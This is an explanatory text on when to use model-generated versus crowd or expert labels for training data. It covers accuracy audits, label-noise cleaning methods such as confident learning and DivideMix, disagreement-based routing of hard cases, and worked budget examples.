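When a model labels about as well as a crowd, it usually makes sense for the model to label most of the training data. People's time is then better spent on the test set and on the model's repeated mistakes. This depends on how accurate the model and the crowd are on the specific task, so the work should start by auditing both.

### Auditing both sources

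In an audit, an expert labels a random sample of items without seeing the crowd's answers or the model's. Suppose the sample has 400 items, each with two possible labels. Both sources are right on 300 items and both are wrong on 20. The model alone is right on 50, and the crowd alone is right on 30. The model is therefore right 87.5% of the time and the crowd 82.5%.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this gap. Like the comparison of two students on a shared test, it uses only the 80 items on which one source is right and the other wrong. The test statistic is

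$$\frac{(50-30)^2}{50+30}=5.0,$$

and a value this large would occur about 2.5% of the time if the sources were equally accurate ($p\approx0.025$). The model is therefore probably more accurate, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 5-point gap runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. With the same proportions in a sample of 100, the statistic would be only 1.25 ($p\approx0.26$).

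The crowd can also be better on one group of items even when the model is better on average. Suppose 40 of the 400 items are comments about border control, and that only the crowd is right on 14 of these and only the model is right on 2. Using the crowd's labels for these comments and the model's for the rest would give 362 correct labels, compared with 350 from using the model's labels for everything. Someone who finds such a group by searching through the audit should confirm it on new items, because some groups will look different by chance.

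The human and machine labels disagree on 80 items in the test, so an expert who settled only those would raise accuracy to 95% by checking a fifth of the data. The 20 mistakes that both sources share would remain, because the expert wouldn't review items on which the sources agree. The test doesn't show which labels would train the better student model, since that also depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

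### Finding suspect human labels

Someone who already has human labels can use a model to find the ones most likely to be wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Divide the data into four parts, train a model on three of them, and record its class probabilities for the fourth. Repeat this until every example has probabilities from a model that didn't train on it.
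2. For each class, take the examples with that label and average the probability that the model gives the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probabilities reach their thresholds, and treat the most probable of these as the likely true class. If it differs from the given label, the label is suspect.
4. Remove the suspect examples and train a new model on the rest, with extra weight for classes that seem to have many wrong labels.

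The separate thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 90% for "crow" and 60% for "raven". If the model gives a photograph labelled "crow" a 35% probability of "crow" and 65% of "raven", the label is flagged because 65% is above the raven threshold. If it gives a photograph labelled "raven" 65% for "crow" and 35% for "raven", the label isn't flagged, even though "crow" is the model's top answer, because neither probability reaches its threshold.

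Counting the suspect labels for each pair of classes can also reveal badly defined classes. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles. Redefining the classes would help more here than asking another worker to label the pictures.

The method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class, but crowd errors also depend on the individual picture. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors the method flagged on CIFAR-10 didn't match those that people recognised. So it is safer to have people check the flagged labels than to delete them all. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people check flagged labels in their audit of test sets.

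### Replacing them automatically

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, replace suspect labels during training, without asking anyone. Their method relies on networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones:

1. Train two networks on all the given labels for a short time, such as 10 passes through CIFAR-10.
2. Calculate each example's loss under the first network. Fit two overlapping bell curves to these losses, and let $w$ be the probability that an example belongs to the curve with the lower losses. A high $w$ suggests that the given label is correct.
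3. If $w$ is at least 0.5, keep the example as labelled for training the second network. Otherwise, discard its label and treat it as unlabelled. Use the second network's losses to divide the data for the first network in the same way.
4. Replace each label $y$ that was kept with $wy+(1-w)p$, where $p$ is the prediction of the network in training. For the unlabelled examples, use the average prediction of both networks.
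5. Make these soft labels more decisive, train on blends of pairs of examples, as in mixup, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose $w=0.7$ for a photograph labelled "crow", and the network gives "crow" a probability of 40%. The new label is $0.7+0.3\times0.4=82\%$ "crow", which step 5 raises to about 95%.

Each network trains on the other's division of the data to limit confirmation bias. The two start from different random parameters and tend to make different mistakes, so one can reject a wrong label that the other has accepted.

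The method works less well when the errors follow a pattern, because a network can learn the pattern during step 1, leaving nearly all the losses close to zero. Li, Socher and Hoi reduce this problem by penalising very confident predictions in that step.

Newer methods handle real human errors somewhat better. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on Wei and colleagues' crowd labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first row below comes from experiments with different settings, so it is only a rough baseline.

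| Method | CIFAR-10, one worker's labels | CIFAR-10, any wrong label used | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| DivideMix (2020) | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| ProMix (2023) | 97.4% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| LSL (2024) | | 94.6% | 74.5% |
| XMix (2026) | 97.5% | 96.4% | 74.2% |

DivideMix brought most of the improvement over ordinary training, and ProMix added another 2 to 4 points. XMix improved on ProMix by at most 0.4 points and scored slightly below LSL on CIFAR-100.

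XMix uses a network pretrained without labels to find pictures with similar features, then labels each suspect picture based on the predictions for its neighbours. This makes it much more accurate than ProMix when almost every label is wrong. With 95% artificial noise on CIFAR-10, XMix reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 55.1% for ProMix. Crowd labels are rarely that bad, so the improvement has little practical value for them.

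Other work from 2025 doesn't change this conclusion much. *SelectMix* (2025) reports accuracy 2.5 points above its best competitor on the CIFAR-100 crowd labels at the end of training, but comparable accuracy when each method is measured at its best point in training. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) changes only the loss function and reaches 62.2%, well below DivideMix.

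Human errors are still harder to repair than random ones. On CIFAR-100, XMix scored 80.3% with 50% artificial noise but only 74.2% with the crowd labels, about 40% of which are wrong. Part of this gap may come from pictures that show two classes.

### Sending people the hardest cases

Disagreement between models is a cheap way to find difficult items. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used it in a project that sorts tutors' remarks to pupils into 30 categories. Six language models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks using an early version of the experts' instructions. The researchers scored the disagreement on each remark as

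$$D=\frac{-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of models that chose category $c$. The score is 0 if all six agree and 1 if all six differ. It rises with the variety of answers as well as with how evenly they split, so a 4–1–1 split scores 0.48 and a 3–3 split only 0.39.

Two experts then labelled 120 disputed remarks and explained each choice. They didn't see the models' answers, so they avoided the anchoring that Schroeder and colleagues found. A language model used the experts' labels and reasons to rewrite the instructions, and the six models labelled 4,032 test remarks using the new instructions. The table compares this with other ways of revising the instructions.

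| Instructions | Accuracy of the models' combined labels |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a language model alone | 53.1% |
| Rewritten by a language model, then partly edited by the experts | 53.7% |
| Rewritten using the experts' answers to questions | 60.5% |
| Rewritten using the experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |
| The experts' own final version, after six months | 57.8% |

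Using 120 labels to improve the instructions affected every label the models produced afterwards, while only correcting those 120 would have changed less than 2% of the 6,595 labels. The experts gained little by editing the language model's proposals, perhaps because the model had no information about how they would settle disputed cases.

The 120 labels took each expert about 2.8 hours, but the same two experts had already spent six months working with the data, so the result doesn't show that three hours can replace those months. They had also practised on the other revision methods before labelling the disputed remarks, and they produced the test labels. The result comes from one project and needs repeating with experts who are new to the data.

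Choosing difficult items is less clearly useful when the aim is to collect training labels. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which TikTok comments to label next, including picking those the classifier was least sure about. None reliably beat random choice. With human labels, macro-F1 averaged over the rounds of labelling was 0.658 for uncertain comments and 0.647 for random ones. A language model had already removed the off-topic comments, so selection might help more in an unfiltered collection.

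*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people write simple labelling rules and review items on which the rules conflict or the model has low confidence. The paper reports accuracy equal to or higher than that of three alternatives in much less labelling time, though one alternative was the now outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### A speech pipeline that uses people sparingly

*Typhoon ASR Real-time* (Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between models to build about 11,000 hours of Thai training data. Three versions of Whisper transcribed each recording, and the system accepted a transcript if at least two were identical. If all three differed, it used the one from the model with the best record. It sent a transcript to a person only if the text contained numerals or special punctuation.

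People therefore handled text that was hard to format. A number such as 10150 can be read aloud as a quantity or digit by digit, so a person had to check which words the speaker used. People did not handle speech that was hard to hear, and recordings on which all three models disagreed could enter the training data without a human check.

Exact agreement is a strict test for long recordings. Suppose three models each get 95% of words right, with independent mistakes. At least two would transcribe a ten-word sentence perfectly about 65% of the time, so roughly a third of sentences would depend on one model's unconfirmed transcript. Sending some of these to people, or giving them less weight in training, might have improved the data.

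The researchers trained the large version of Whisper on their data and compared it with an existing Thai model of the same design. On difficult online videos, the new model's character error rate was 6.3%, against 10.4% for the existing one. This gain combines the effects of agreement between models, consistent spelling rules and different recordings. The test transcripts also followed the new model's spelling rules. On the public FLEURS test, the new model did worse with the original transcripts (10.0% against 6.3%) but better after the researchers rewrote them to follow its rules (5.7% against 7.9%). The pipeline clearly produced useful data, but we can't tell from this experiment how much the routing contributed.

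### When mixing hurts

Adding machine labels to good human labels can make a model worse if the two follow different rules. For example, if people always split a certain compound word and the labelling model never does, a student model trained on both sets of labels receives contradictory answers for the same word.

*khammoon* (Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, measured this effect in Thai, which has no spaces between words. The researchers wanted a small model that divides text into its smallest meaningful units. A language model marked the boundaries in 70 million characters. It was usually right, but it left whole many common compounds that the guidelines said to split. Within Thai text, 20 strings accounted for 39% of the boundaries it missed.

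The researchers corrected the machine labels in two rounds, using 1,484 human-labelled sentences. They first took the strings that people had always divided the same way and copied those divisions across the whole collection. They then trained a model on the result, fine-tuned it on the human-labelled sentences, and used it to correct strings that those sentences didn't contain.

The table shows F1 for boundaries on 768 other human-labelled sentences. Each column is for a model first trained on one version of the machine labels. The last two rows show that model's F1 after further training on human labels alone or on an equal mixture of human and machine labels.

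| Further training | Uncorrected machine labels | Labels after round 1 | Labels after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9772 | 0.9916 | 0.9955 |
| Human labels only | 0.9971 | 0.9970 | 0.9974 |
| Half human, half machine | 0.9928 | 0.9957 | 0.9972 |

Mixing in uncorrected machine labels lowered F1 by 0.0043, which more than doubled its distance from a perfect score, from 0.0029 to 0.0072. After both rounds of correction, mixing in the machine labels lowered F1 by only 0.0002.

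The researchers still chose the mixture for their final model because training only on human labels made the model forget patterns missing from the human-labelled sentences. For example, "COVID-19" never appeared in those sentences, and text in them was always split at hyphens, so the model began splitting the name into three pieces. The machine-labelled text covered more kinds of writing, although its labels were less accurate. On 2,000 documents from other fields, the final model scored 0.992, compared with 0.962 for the language model that supplied the machine labels.

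Mixing human and machine labels neither helps nor hurts much when one source makes up a tiny part of the data, as when Hwang and colleagues added 1,000 hours of human transcripts to their pseudo-labels.

### How far a few clean labels go

Many methods for unreliable labels need a small set of correct ones to choose settings or decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that methods for weak supervision, where training labels come from cheap sources such as keyword rules, relied heavily on the clean labels set aside for validation. Training directly on those clean labels was a much more efficient way to use them. They concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated the benefits of weak supervision.

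In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) dispute how widely such findings apply. They argue that existing benchmarks often use simple tasks or poorly written rules, and they built one with more classes, rarer classes and subjects that need expert knowledge. A few clean labels are less likely to be enough for such tasks because they may include hardly any examples of a rare class.

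The warning about validation labels still matters for research on pseudo-labels, because correct labels kept for validation could be used for training instead. Das and colleagues retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with strong noise and reached 63.8% accuracy, using 5,000 correctly labelled images only for validation. In Arazo and colleagues' experiments, a network trained directly on 4,000 correct labels was about 81% accurate. The networks and training differed, and Das and colleagues were studying private labels that nobody could replace. Still, comparing their method with direct training on the 5,000 images would have been informative.

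Other results depend on how good the "clean" labels are. The experts' labels for cybersecurity tweets outperformed a much larger set of machine labels, but single crowd votes on TikTok comments had no such advantage. Zhu and colleagues' advice is therefore best supported for carefully checked labels. A strong language model can also be much more accurate than the keyword rules common in weak supervision.

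### Dividing a budget

At Hakimi and colleagues' prices, a crowd vote cost $0.083 and a machine label $0.001, so one vote cost as much as 83 machine labels. Suppose someone with $300 wants to train a classifier on a similar task, and an audit has shown that the model is about as accurate as a single worker. One reasonable plan is:

| Purpose | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 600 comments, three crowd votes each | $149.40 |
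| Training labels, first version | 25,000 machine labels | $25.00 |
| Correction | 400 other comments, three crowd votes each | $99.60 |
| Training labels, after revising the instructions | 25,000 machine labels | $25.00 |
| Total | | $299.00 |

Half the money goes to the test set because every later decision depends on it. If a classifier is about 85% accurate, 600 test comments are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many comments and cost about $600, which isn't worthwhile here.

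Spending the correction budget only on replacing individual labels improves accuracy very little. Suppose 87% of 25,000 machine labels are right, which leaves 3,250 wrong, and assume that the majority votes are always correct. Checking 400 comments at random would fix about 52 labels and raise accuracy by 0.2 points. Checking 400 comments on which two models disagreed would fix 160 labels if 40% of them were wrong, and raise accuracy by 0.6 points.

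The same 400 comments could be much more valuable if they revealed a repeated mistake. If one misunderstanding caused a fifth of the errors, new instructions that corrected it would fix 650 labels and raise accuracy by 2.6 points. The plan therefore pays for a second round of machine labelling. The correction comments must stay out of the test set, because instructions written to fit them would make the model look better than it is.

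Spending the whole $300 on crowd training labels would buy about 3,600 single votes and leave nothing for testing. With only $50, it would still make sense to spend about $37 on three votes for each of 150 test comments and $10 on 10,000 machine labels. The test would then be accurate only to within about 6 points, which is enough to detect a bad model but not to tell two similar ones apart.

These budgets leave out expert time, which is most useful on test comments that crowd workers label differently. Pairs of workers in the TikTok study agreed 80% of the time, which implies that three workers would not all agree on about 30% of comments. An expert would therefore need to settle about 180 of the 600 test comments.
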